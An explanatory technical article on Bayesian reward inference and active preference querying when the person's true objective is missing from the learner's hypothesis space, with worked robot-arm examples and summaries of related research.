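# Reward inference when the true human objective is missing from the hypothesis space

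## How a machine infers what a person wants, and how the true objective can be left out

Reward inference is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what she does, so that a machine can act on it. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving as their example. Both could drive, but neither felt able to state exactly how a good driver weighs speed against following distance, lane changes and the nearness of pedestrians. A learner can instead watch the driver, compare the behaviour with a set of candidate goals, and give more probability to the candidates that fit. But someone has to supply those candidates, and the person's actual goal may not be among them.

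A robot arm moves cups from a shelf to a kitchen table. Its software scores each movement by its efficiency, how close the cup stays to the table, and how far it stays from a laptop. The person beside the arm cares instead about how far the cup stays from her own body. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this set-up to test a learner on an objective it cannot express. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) had already described what goes wrong when the person pushes the moving arm away from herself. The push also changes the arm's height above the table. A standard learner has no term for the cup's distance from her body, so it infers that she wants cups carried lower, and the arm carries them lower from then on.

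### Rewards, features and evidence

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes, or whole courses of action, by how much a person wants them. (A cost function is the same rule with the sign reversed, and robotics papers often prefer it.) Designers usually build the rule from features, which are measurable aspects of an outcome. A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. For the cup:

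R(ξ; θ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + θ₃Φ₃(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, the arm's full path over time. Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃ measure the three features along that path, and θ is the list of their weights. Bobu and colleagues compute efficiency from the sum of squared velocities and the table feature from the distance to the table at each time step. Their laptop feature measures how deep the path cuts into a sphere around the laptop. Lower values are better for all three features, so they count negatively in a reward. The weights (0, 1, 0) describe someone who cares only about the arm's distance from the table.

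The hypothesis space is the set of candidate reward functions to which the learner assigns nonzero probability. Here, each candidate is a list of weights, and none includes a weight for the person's body. If the laptop were always right in front of her, a large laptop weight might substitute for the missing one, but only until she moved the laptop.

A person can give evidence about the weights in several ways. In a demonstration, she performs the task herself, for instance by guiding the arm by hand. In a correction, she changes what the robot is already doing, as with the push. In a comparison, she sees two trajectories and picks one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices from a set of options, called the choice set. For a comparison, the set is explicit because she sees both options. For a demonstration, it is every trajectory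 she could have shown, and for a correction, every push she could have given. The learner also needs to map her choice to a trajectory it can score. For example, it maps a push to the planned path bent in the direction of the push.

### The choice formula and the update

People do not always take the best option, so the learner needs a rule for imperfect choice. The usual rule is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person picks each option c from the choice set C with probability proportional to exp(beta × r(c)), where r(c) is the option's reward and beta is a number.

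P(c | θ, C) = exp(β · R(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β · R(c′; θ))

The sum runs over every option c′ in C, and beta is the rationality parameter. When beta is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it grows, she gets closer to always choosing the best option. One justification for this form, from Jeon and colleagues, is that the Boltzmann rule is the distribution that adds the fewest assumptions when all we know is how far her choices fall short of the best reward on average. A larger shortfall means a smaller beta.

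Bayes' rule turns the formula round, from the probability of a choice given the weights to the probability of the weights given a choice:

P(θ | c) = P(c | θ, C) · P(θ) / Σ P(c | θ′, C) · P(θ′)

P(θ) is the prior, the probability before the evidence, and P(θ | c) is the posterior, the probability after it. The sum in the denominator runs over every candidate θ′ in the hypothesis space.

This example uses invented numbers to show the update. The three candidates are that the person cares only about efficiency, only about the table, or only about the laptop, and each has a prior probability of one third. She can leave the arm on its path or push it. The pushed path scores 0.5 worse on efficiency, 1 better on closeness to the table, and the same on the laptop. With beta set to 2, a person who cares only about the table pushes with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1), or 0.88. The same calculation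 gives the probability of a push under each of the other two candidates. If she pushes, multiplying each probability by its prior and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the posterior.

| Candidate | Prior | Chance of a push | Posterior after one push | After five such pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency only | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.16 | below 0.01 |
| Table only | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
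| Laptop only | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

She pushed because the cup came too close to her. The learner calculates correctly, but after five pushes it assigns 94% probability to a false hypothesis.

### Three ways to get the person wrong

In this example, the error occurs because no θ in the list of candidate rewards represents what she wants. The formula can also be wrong in two other ways, and either can produce an equally confident error.

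One concerns the model of how people choose, the exponential with its beta. Suppose the person cares about the laptop and the laptop feature is present. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright while demonstrating the movement, so her paths pass the laptop at varying distances. A learner with a single beta infers from this variation that she doesn't care about the laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, build their method around a case like this. They give each feature its own beta, and her behaviour depends only on the product of each feature's weight and beta. When the laptop's beta is near zero, every value of its weight fits the demonstrations equally well, so the learner can't tell from the data whether she doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it.

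Systematic habits cause similar errors. In a post on misspecified models of human behaviour, Steinhardt and Evans imagine Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. One model treats her choices as optimal apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it assigns a very high probability to the paper mattering little to her. A second model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overweight immediate costs and rewards, and never assigns that conclusion a high probability.

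The remaining fault is a wrong assumption about the person's options, the set C over which the choice formula sums. Suppose the person wants the cup as low as possible but guides the arm from a chair, where she cannot press it below a certain height. If the learner counts the lower paths among her options, it will infer that she prefers middling heights. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, illustrate the same error with a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The harm from such an error depends on how the real and assumed choice sets overlap.

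These faults can occur together, but they need different repairs. With a more accurate model of her attention or reach, the learner can still find the right weights, because they are already in the hypothesis space. But improving beta or C cannot add the body-distance feature if it is missing.

### Uncertainty about which candidate is right

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every candidate, and it is tempting to read a spread-out posterior as general caution. The probabilities always sum to one over the list, however, so they express only how the candidates compare with each other. Suppose a push has probability 0.80 under one candidate and 0.40 under each of two others. From equal priors, the posterior is 50%, 25% and 25%. Now suppose the probabilities are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The posterior is again 50%, 25% and 25%. In the second case the push may be a fluke under every candidate,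 but the division in Bayes' rule removes that information. (The low figures alone would not prove a misfit. If she had hundreds of possible pushes, each would be improbable, and one would have to ask how probable an ordinary push is under the best candidate.)

Bobu and colleagues (2018) distinguished asking which hypothesis is correct from asking whether any is. Bayes' rule helps only with the first question. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by a likelihood, so a reward function with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the person does. More evidence may not reveal that the true reward function is missing. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026), a work on experimental discovery, proves for a simple statistical model that a learner choosing its own experiments can grow steadily more confident within its class of theories while gathering no evidence on whether the class is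 adequate.

A designer can't simply add a candidate called "none of these", because Bayes' rule requires a prediction of behaviour for each candidate, and a designer who never thought of body distance can't supply one. A workable substitute is to infer beta along with the weights, since a beta near zero predicts random behaviour under any weights.

### Why designers restrict the candidates

Computation is one obstacle for a designer who might want to start with a far larger space. The choice formula sums over every trajectory the arm could follow, and the update sums over every candidate. Bobu and colleagues could compute neither sum exactly, even with three features, so they sampled 1,500 trajectories and reduced the weights and beta to a finite grid. Merker and colleagues infer which subset of features a person neglected. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, from 16 with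 4 features to more than a million with 20, so they use a large language model to favour the features likely to matter for the task.

Data are the other obstacle. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm will probably come close to the expert's performance if the number of demonstrations is at least

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k / δ)

where k is the number of features, ε the tolerated shortfall, δ the tolerated chance of failure and γ the rate at which future reward loses value. With δ at 5%, going from 4 features to 64 multiplies this number by about 25. The bound says how many demonstrations suffice, and fewer may do in practice.

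Neural networks can learn a reward from raw measurements without a list of features, but they need more data than a household user is likely to provide. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) tested such a network on a robot arm with sets of ten demonstrations, chosen to be as informative as possible. The learned reward varied widely depending on which demonstrations were used, a sign of overfitting. A richer set of candidate rewards also makes it more likely that several of them explain the same behaviour. A handful of demonstrations can be enough to select one partly because the candidates are restricted.

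A larger space also doesn't guarantee that the right objective is in it. Bobu and colleagues describe a feature list as the first few terms of an infinite series that could represent any preference. Designers can keep more terms, but they always leave some out.

### From Bayesian inference to the missing objective

Early research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour rather than learning behaviour from a reward, focused on a different problem, that too many rewards fit. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that a large set of reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal, and used rules of thumb to pick one. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the whole set and put a probability distribution over it, using a Boltzmann-type formula for the expert's actions.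 Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed a related probabilistic method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the expert's reward comes from a known prior. In their small test worlds, with a separate reward for every state, a uniform prior covers any reward within fixed limits, so the assumption does little harm as long as the states record everything that matters. It does more harm when a few features replace the states. Abbeel and Ng had already noted in 2004 that if the features capture the true reward except for a residual, the learner's extra loss is at most proportional to the largest value of that residual. This is reassuring when the residual is small, but in the cup example the residual is everything the person cares about.

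Two 2017 papers addressed the omission explicitly. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied a robot whose model has fewer features than the person's reward, and separately examined the effect of a wrong rationality parameter. The paper divides by beta where the formula above multiplies, so its usual value of 2 corresponds to 0.5 here. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) considered a designer who writes a reward for terrain made of dirt, grass and a target, and forgets that lava might exist. Its method treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one and keeps a distribution over rewards the designer might have meant. Bobu and colleagues later objected that even this distribution assumes the intended reward is in the hypothesis space.

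Their 2018 paper focused on the missing objective and used the push as its example. Current work still often takes the feature list as given. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulate a robot arm carrying coffee past a laptop and a person. The feature list now includes distance to the person, but the method assumes that a suitable list is available before learning starts.

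## What happens to belief and to the value of asking when every candidate reward is wrong

When no candidate reward matches what the person wants, a Bayesian learner with enough evidence usually gives nearly all its probability to a single wrong candidate. Because it uses the same probabilities to decide whether a question is worth asking, the error also affects what it tries to find out.

### Belief settles on the closest candidate

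Suppose a person faces the same choice between X and Y 100 times, and the learner has two candidate rewards. Under candidate 1 she picks X with probability 0.8, and under candidate 2 with probability 0.3. She actually picks X 60 times, for a reason that neither candidate includes. If the learner started with even odds, Bayes' rule now puts the odds in favour of candidate 1 at

(0.8 / 0.3)⁶⁰ × (0.2 / 0.7)⁴⁰ ≈ 6,200 to 1

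Yet candidate 1 fits the data badly, and it leads only because candidate 2 fits even worse. Candidate 1 predicts about 80 picks of X with a standard deviation of 4, so the observed 60 is five standard deviations too low. Candidate 2 predicts about 30, and 60 is more than six standard deviations above that.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a prediction q is from the true probabilities p:

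D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x))

The sum runs over the possible choices. The divergence is zero when the prediction matches the true probabilities and positive otherwise. If the person's true rate of picking X is 0.6, the divergence is 0.105 for candidate 1 and 0.192 for candidate 2, using natural logarithms. The difference, 0.0874, is the average amount by which each new choice raises the log odds of candidate 1. Over 100 choices the increase is 8.74, and exp(8.74) is the 6,200 above. After 200 choices at the same rate, the odds are 39 million to 1, even though candidate 1's divergence is still 0.105.

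Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a set he called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the true value when the model is correct, but it can contain several values when the model is wrong, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges. The two candidates above would behave this way if the person picked X about 56.1% of the time, the rate at which their divergences are equal. The log odds would then rise and fall without limit, and the learner would forever alternate between being nearly certain of candidate 1 and nearly certain of candidate 2. Near that rate, small differences in behaviour determine which candidate the learner favours. With 55 picks of X instead of 60, the odds are 11 to 1 in favour of candidate 2.

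For a short list of candidates, little more than the law of large numbers is needed to show that the posterior concentrates on those closest to the true distribution. For infinitely many candidates, *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved that the posterior concentrates near the candidates with the smallest divergence from the true distribution, among those the prior allows. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gave examples in which the usual condition on the prior is not enough to guarantee this. Both papers mainly treat independent observations from one fixed distribution, but a person who gets tired or adapts to the robot doesn't produce such data. It is reasonable to expect convergence to the closest candidate for real users, but nobody has proved it in general.

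"Closest" also describes only how well a candidate reward predicts behaviour. A candidate can predict a person's choices better than the others do, yet maximising it can still lead to an action she would hate.

### The value of an answer

The value of information is the expected reward of the best action after hearing an answer, minus the expected reward of the best action now:

VOI = Σ P(y) · maxₐ E[R(a) | y] − maxₐ E[R(a)]

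Here y is a possible answer, P(y) is its probability, and a is an action. For each answer, the learner works out how likely that answer is, what it would do after hearing it, and how well it would expect to do. It asks if the resulting value of asking is larger than the cost of asking.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The proof starts with the action that is best before the agent asks a question, a*. After any answer, the agent could still take a*, so the best action at that point has at least as high an expected reward as a*. Averaged over the possible answers, the expected reward of a* equals its expected reward before the question, so the average for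 the best action can't be lower than that. It is higher if some answer would change the agent's choice.

The proof requires that asking neither reduce the agent's utility in itself nor change what the actions lead to, and that the agent update by Bayes' rule on something it has learned for certain. Graves (1989) showed in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that the result also holds when the agent is unsure what it has observed. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion false and examines what the proof presupposes.

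Good's theorem guarantees that an agent about to receive free information expects it to help or, at worst, make no difference. The expected reward of a* averages back to its earlier value only if P(y) is the agent's own probability for each answer, and the rewards in the formula are the ones the agent's candidates assign. If the true reward is missing from the list of candidates, both the probabilities of the answers and the rewards of the actions can be wrong, so asking can either help or hurt in practice.

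### A question that makes things worse

A robot carrying a cup of coffee has to choose between three actions. A and B could be quick routes that pass close to a person's face, and C a slower route that keeps clear of her. None of the robot's candidate rewards includes her distance from the cup.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward under candidate 1 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Reward under candidate 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
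| True reward | −20 | −25 | 5 |

The robot can ask her whether she prefers A or B for a fee of 2. It expects her to say A if candidate 1 is right and B if candidate 2 is right, so it believes her answer would show which candidate is right.

Suppose the robot starts with 90% of its belief on candidate 1. The expected reward is then 9 for action A, 1 for B and 6 for C. After an answer, the robot would expect to get 10, so the value of asking is 1. This is less than the fee, so the robot takes A without asking and gets a true reward of −20.

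Now suppose the robot starts with 50% belief in each candidate. A and B both have an expected reward of 5, so C is the best choice at 6. Asking is worth 10 − 6 = 4, which is more than the fee of 2, so the robot asks. The person dislikes both A and B but finds A less bad, so she answers A. The robot concludes that candidate 1 is right and takes A instead of C. If it had not asked, it would have taken C and earned 5. Asking leaves the person worse off by 25 in reward plus the fee, although the robot expected a net gain of 2.

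The same calculation works for every starting belief.

| Initial belief in candidate 1 | What the robot does | True reward, less any fee | True reward if it could not ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Takes B | −25 | −25 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Asks, then takes A | −22 | −25 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Asks, then takes A | −22 | 5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Asks, then takes A | −22 | −20 |
| Above 0.8 | Takes A | −20 | −20 |

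The robot never ends up taking C, whatever it believes at the start. If the fee were higher than 4, the robot would never ask, and it would take C whenever its belief in candidate 1 was between 0.4 and 0.6, so a higher fee would have protected her. Asking does help when that belief is between 0.2 and 0.4, because it moves the robot from B to A, which saves 5 for a fee of 2.

One might blame the question, since it never gave the person a chance to mention C. But suppose the robot starts at 50% and asks "A or C?" instead. She says C. Candidate 1 predicts that she would choose A, so the robot moves to candidate 2 and takes B, the worst action of all. (With a rationality parameter of 1 in the Boltzmann choice formula, its belief in candidate 2 rises to 98%.)

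Asking about every pair does not help either. She would answer that she prefers A to B, C to A and C to B. Candidate 1 predicts two of those answers correctly and candidate 2 only one. With beta still at 1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 in favour of candidate 1, and the robot takes A even though she has just said that she prefers C to both A and B. It treats her answers as evidence about which candidate is right, and no candidate ranks C first. As before, its belief converges to the closest wrong candidate, and here it also acts on that belief.

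### When the learner stops asking

A learner that chooses questions by their value of information stops asking once no question is worth more than its fee. In the example, when the robot's belief p in candidate 1 is above 0.6, the question is worth 10 × (1 − p), which drops below the fee at p = 0.8. More generally, an answer can't be worth more than the learner's estimate of the probability that the leading candidate is wrong, times the most it could lose by acting on that candidate. With the payoffs above and odds of 6,200 to 1 in favor of the leading candidate, this limit is less than 0.002.

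So the computed value of asking falls towards zero as belief concentrates, whether it concentrates on the truth or on the closest mistake. Someone watching the robot go quiet can infer that its remaining candidates agree about what to do, or that they differ too little to justify the fee. She can't infer that the robot understands her. (A question to which every candidate predicts the same answer is worth nothing from the start, and the off-switch game, a model of whether a robot lets a person shut it down, uses the same kind of calculation.)

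A common alternative is expected information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the candidates, regardless of how the answer affects action. The question "A or B?" has an expected gain of one bit at even odds and 0.47 bits at 90% to 10%. A learner that asks until the gain falls below a threshold such as 0.1 bits would ask in both cases and still take A in both. Its uncertainty also covers only the candidates on its list.

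A designer can also fix the number of questions in advance. The algorithm in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) does this, repeatedly choosing a query, collecting a label and updating until it reaches a set budget. A budget prevents false confidence from ending the questions early, but the extra answers only update belief over the same candidates. In the payoff example, all three comparisons together still led to A.

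### How existing systems score their questions

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, built a robot that decides during a task whether to interrupt a person with a question. It first trains on a distribution of tasks, each with its own reward function, and keeps a posterior over which task the person has in mind. At each step, it considers pairs of actions it could ask her to compare, and calculates how either reply would change the posterior and how much that would improve its next action. It asks the most valuable question if that value is above a threshold, which the researchers set to produce roughly the number of questions they wanted. The robot models the person's replies using the Boltzmann formula with a fixed beta.

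They tested the method with 22 people in a driving simulator. Among participants who cared most about speed, the car's average speed differed from the preferred speed by 7.9%, compared with 14.7% for a version that asked when it was uncertain and 11.3% for one that asked at random. The method also asked slightly fewer questions than either. These are good results for value-based asking when the training tasks cover the person's preference. Participants stated a preferred lane and speed, and the training tasks varied both. No participant's main concern was outside the task distribution, so the study doesn't show how the threshold behaves in that case.

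The calculation also assumes that the robot will ask nothing more later in the task, which makes acting now look worse than it is. It then averages the values of policies that are each given their own task, which makes acting look better than it is when those policies would later choose different actions. Myers and colleagues suggest that these two errors may partly cancel out. Both errors concern uncertainty among known tasks, so correcting them would not add a missing task.

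Other systems use expected information gain. In their work on asking smarter questions, Merker and colleagues choose the pair of trajectories that maximises

I(w; y) = H(w) − E[H(w | y)]

where w is the list of reward weights, y is the person's answer and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They estimate this from a sample of possible weights. Their improvement lies in the prior. A standard learner starts from what earlier demonstrations suggested, including the errors on features that the person neglected while demonstrating, and its first questions go towards undoing those errors. Merker and colleagues instead make the prior flat for the neglected features, keep it confident for the well-taught ones, and concentrate it near zero for features that a language model considers irrelevant. In simulation this beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions.

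The gain shows how strongly the prior determines which questions look useful. This dependence may also be a weakness. If the language model wrongly dismisses a feature on the list, the learner starts out nearly sure that its weight is zero, and information gain favours questions about features whose weights are still in doubt.

### Choosing questions with the wrong model

The robot's choice of questions can also change which wrong candidate it ends up believing. Suppose it can ask about its route or its speed, and each question offers two options, X and Y. On route questions, candidates 1 and 2 predict X with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, as before. On speed questions, they predict X with probabilities 0.4 and 0.7. The person picks X 60% of the time on both. Answers about the route favour candidate 1, and answers about speed favour candidate 2. If more than about 40% of the questions concern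 the route, belief settles on candidate 1, and otherwise on candidate 2.

A learner that maximises information gain will ask only about the route, because the candidates disagree more about it. When the candidates are equally likely, a route question has an expected information gain of 0.19 bits and a speed question 0.07. The learner becomes certain of candidate 1, which is the worse guide to her preferences about speed. If the true reward were among the candidates, either kind of question would eventually identify it, and the mix of questions would affect only how long that took.

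An active learner uses its model both to choose data and to interpret them, so a wrong model does harm at both steps. To analyse this, Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the squared error of a prediction into three parts: the error of the best available candidate, the distance between that candidate and the one actually learned, and an interaction between the two. Suppose the true value is 5, the best candidate predicts 7 and the learned one predicts 8. The squared error is 9, made up of 4 from the best candidate's error, 1 from the distance and 4 from the interaction. If the learned candidate instead predicts 6, the interaction is −4 and the squared error is only 1, so missing the best candidate can help if the miss is towards the true value.

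Their remedy is to choose data that are informative, resemble the situations the model will face in use, and counteract its built-in bias. In their experiments, combining all three criteria did better than using either of the first two alone or both together. The analysis concerns predictions of a numerical quantity and applies to reward learning only by analogy. The direction of the bias would also be hard to estimate for a learner that has never measured the relevant feature.

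Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, also observe that expected information gain relies on the model both to predict the answers and to interpret them, so it can favour experiments that look highly informative but turn out not to be. They take a more pessimistic approach and assume that the real process is the worst one within a set Kullback–Leibler distance of the model. The resulting rule raises each likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1 before updating, so each observation has less effect on the belief.

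With α at 0.5, the odds in the first example fall from 6,200 to 1 to 79 to 1. They still favor candidate 1, and more data will restore the lost certainty. In the payoff example, the odds after all three comparisons fall from 22,000 to 1 to about 150 to 1, and the robot still takes A. The experimenter also has to choose α before seeing any data from the real process. If α is close to zero, no question looks worth asking.

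### What an omitted feature costs

Some theoretical guarantees tolerate a missing reward, within limits. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an expert whose behaviour doesn't exactly match the true reward. Its guarantee requires that some nearby reward in the hypothesis space explain what the expert does in every environment. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour, apart from the usual error from limited data. This covers someone who is slightly mistaken about the goal, or whose beta differs from the one the learner assumes, since a different beta only rescales the reward. It doesn't cover the person who wants the cup away from her body, because a reward weight on the laptop can stand in for that preference only until the laptop moves.

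*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) uses "misspecification" to mean that the learner has no policy that reproduces the expert's behaviour. Its analysis still assumes that the true reward is in the reward class, so its results don't apply when the true objective is missing.

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, measured the effect of omission directly in simulated users of assistive robots. Their system tries control settings, measures outcomes for the user and asks whether she prefers the new setting to the previous one. It scores each possible trial by how much that trial should reduce uncertainty about comparisons that are still close calls. In the main test, with eight outcomes, random trials needed an estimated 958 comparisons to reduce the error in predicting preferences to 10%. Choosing trials by information gain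 took 563, and their method took 413.

Park and Collins then gave the learner the wrong set of outcomes. Leaving out outcomes that mattered to the user "sharply increased preference error", while adding irrelevant ones increased it only modestly. They advise keeping any moderately plausible feature, but not adding every available measurement. They also replaced the flexible reward model with a linear one, and its error levelled off above 10%, even with the better questions.

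The mismatch did little harm when the simulated users' rewards came from a different family of curves than the learner assumed. The error after 1,000 comparisons was between 6.4% and 7.7%, close to the 6.9% for users whose rewards fit the assumed family. The learner could approximate the other curves because it had the right inputs. All of these results come from simulated users whose true rewards the researchers wrote themselves, and the method has not been tested on real people.

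An omission can even have almost no effect on performance. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo et al., 2026) simulates a building in which one agent sets the insulation and airflow and a second agent controls the heating. The first agent infers the second's reward from its behaviour. When the second agent's true reward included interactions between the temperatures of different zones and the inferred reward could not represent them, the first agent scored between −128.4 and −129.5. It scored −129.6 with the correct features, so the omission made no meaningful difference. When it ignored the second agent's reactions, it scored −153.2.

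In that building, the first agent uses the inferred reward only to predict how the heating will respond, and judges the outcome by its own objective, which it knows. A household robot instead maximises the inferred reward. If that reward leaves out the distance between the cup and the person, the robot has no other objective that would make it keep the cup away from her.

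## Why questions about a missing consideration look worthless

In the coffee example, the robot's questions looked valuable, but the answers misled it. Conversely, a question can address exactly what the robot has missed and still score zero, so the robot never asks it.

### A question that every candidate answers with a coin flip

The formula for expected information gain in the previous section gives the same result with the weights and the answer swapped:

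I(w; y) = H(y) − E[H(y | w)]

H(y) is the learner's uncertainty, in bits, about what the person will answer (a fair coin flip has one bit). The second term is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the weights, averaged over the candidates. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which candidate is right. It is zero exactly when every candidate gives the same probabilities to the answers.

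Suppose the robot could ask the person to compare two cup paths that are equally efficient, equally close to the table and equally far from the laptop. One passes 10 centimetres from her face and the other 60. None of the three features distinguishes the paths, so each candidate gives both of them the same reward r, and the Boltzmann formula becomes

P(near) = exp(βr) / (exp(βr) + exp(βr)) = 1/2

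This holds for all weights and all values of beta. H(y) and the second term are both one bit, so the expected information gain is zero. The value of information is also zero, because no answer would change what the robot does.

If the robot asked 20 times anyway and she chose the far path every time, Bayes' rule would multiply every candidate's probability by the same factor and leave the posterior unchanged. Inferring beta along with the weights wouldn't help, since every value of beta predicts a coin flip here. Yet a fair coin has less than one chance in 500,000 of landing the same way 20 times in a row.

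The formula correctly gives these questions a value of zero, because the robot learns nothing from her answers about how much she cares about the table or the laptop. It would learn that its list of features is too short, but the formula doesn't measure that.

The second term, E[H(y | w)], can also make an easy question look hard. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) uses information gain to choose preference questions for robots to ask, partly because hard questions frustrate people. Subtracting the second term penalises questions that a person with the candidate weights would find hard to answer. The near-or-far question receives the largest possible penalty, although the person actually being asked could answer it without thinking.

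The criterion is still widely used. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* adopts it, and *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents that ask users to clarify a request. There, a failed tool call can alert the agent that some detail is missing, whereas a robot gets no error message when it carries a cup past someone's face.

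Exact ties are rare, because two paths that differ in their distance from her will usually also differ a little in height. The candidates might then predict "near" with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The expected gain would be 0.007 bits, compared with 0.19 bits for the route question in the previous section, so the robot would rank the question near the bottom of its list. If it did ask, it would interpret her answer as a preference about height, the same mistake it made with the push.

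### The experiment that the learner never runs

Ma, Gao and colleagues prove in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* that a learner can avoid the revealing question forever. Their example has two experiments. Under the learner's model, experiment 1 returns an unknown number θ plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², and experiment 2 returns only noise around zero. The model is right about experiment 1, but experiment 2 actually returns noise around a nonzero number Δ.

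After n runs of experiment 1, the learner's belief about θ has a variance vₙ, which shrinks with each run but never reaches zero. One more run therefore has an expected information gain of

½ log(1 + vₙ / σ²)

which is always positive. Under the model, the result of experiment 2 doesn't depend on θ, so its expected gain is zero. A learner that always picks the experiment with the larger gain runs experiment 1 every time. The results look exactly as they would if the whole model were correct, and the learner never observes Δ.

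For example, if the initial variance of θ equals σ², the first run of experiment 1 is worth 0.5 bits, the tenth 0.07 and the hundredth 0.007, while any run of experiment 2 is worth zero under the model. A larger Δ wouldn't change these values, because Δ isn't in the learner's calculation. Planning several experiments ahead wouldn't help either, since under the model no number of runs of experiment 2 reveals anything about θ. Choosing at random would do better, because the learner would run experiment 2 half the time. If Δ were twice σ, anyone who compared about ten results with the model could see that something was wrong.

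The paper is about dynamical systems, which change over time according to equations, and its experiments involve no people or rewards. Its argument about information still applies to reward inference, because an observation with the same probability under every candidate can't change the learner's belief about which candidate is right. In the cup example, θ corresponds to the weights, experiment 1 to a question about the table or the laptop, and experiment 2 to the near-or-far question.

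The proof assumes that the model is right about experiment 1. This assumption fits people less well, because a person's concern about her distance from the cup will often affect her answers to other questions. Those answers distort the weights, but the model may also fit them badly, so a robot with a real user could have more evidence that something is missing than the learner in the proof does.

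### Agreement without accuracy

When a question has zero expected information gain, the candidates agree about the answer. They may all be right about it or all leave out the same consideration. The table compares three questions using the two candidates from the earlier route example. One question is new and asks about the cup's handle, which the person doesn't care about.

| Question | Chance of first option, candidate 1 | Chance of first option, candidate 2 | H(y) in bits | Expected gain in bits | What she does |
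|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route X or route Y? | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.19 | Picks X 60% of the time |
| Cup near her or far from her? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | Always picks far |
| Handle to the left or right? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | Picks either |

The candidates predict different answers to the route question, so her answers can reduce the robot's uncertainty about which candidate is right. The robot can't tell the other two questions apart because it predicts a coin flip for both. That prediction is correct for the handle, which she doesn't mind either way, but for the distance it treats a firm preference as noise. A robot that asked wherever H(y) was highest would eventually ask about the distance, but it would also ask about the handle and every other detail that doesn't matter to her.

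Methods designed for ambiguous rewards mostly deal with the first kind of ambiguity. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) considers feedback that fits several rewards equally well, and chooses the next piece of feedback by its worst-case information gain. It assumes a known link between each type of feedback and the reward, for example that a demonstrator acts optimally. If that assumption leaves out something that affects the feedback, choosing for the worst case doesn't correct the omission.

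*Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known* gives a related example in a short dialogue. An AI asks someone what he really wants. He says money, and when the AI asks if he is sure, he says yes. If the AI assumes that he knows his true reward function, it has nothing left to ask and starts maximising money. If it assumes that he has only partial models of what he wants, it goes on to ask about unusual cases, such as having a lot of money but being unable to buy anything and despised by everyone. This hypothetical separates money from the things that usually come with it, whereas asking "are you sure?" again only tests his confidence in his answer. The dialogue is a thought experiment and doesn't explain how the AI would come up with the unusual cases.

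Groups of models have the same problem. *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) measures disagreement within a group by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals expected information gain when the models are weighted equally. Because this divergence can be zero even when the models are wrong, the method also tracks their total uncertainty and checks their accuracy against labelled data. A household robot has no comparable labels for what its user wants.

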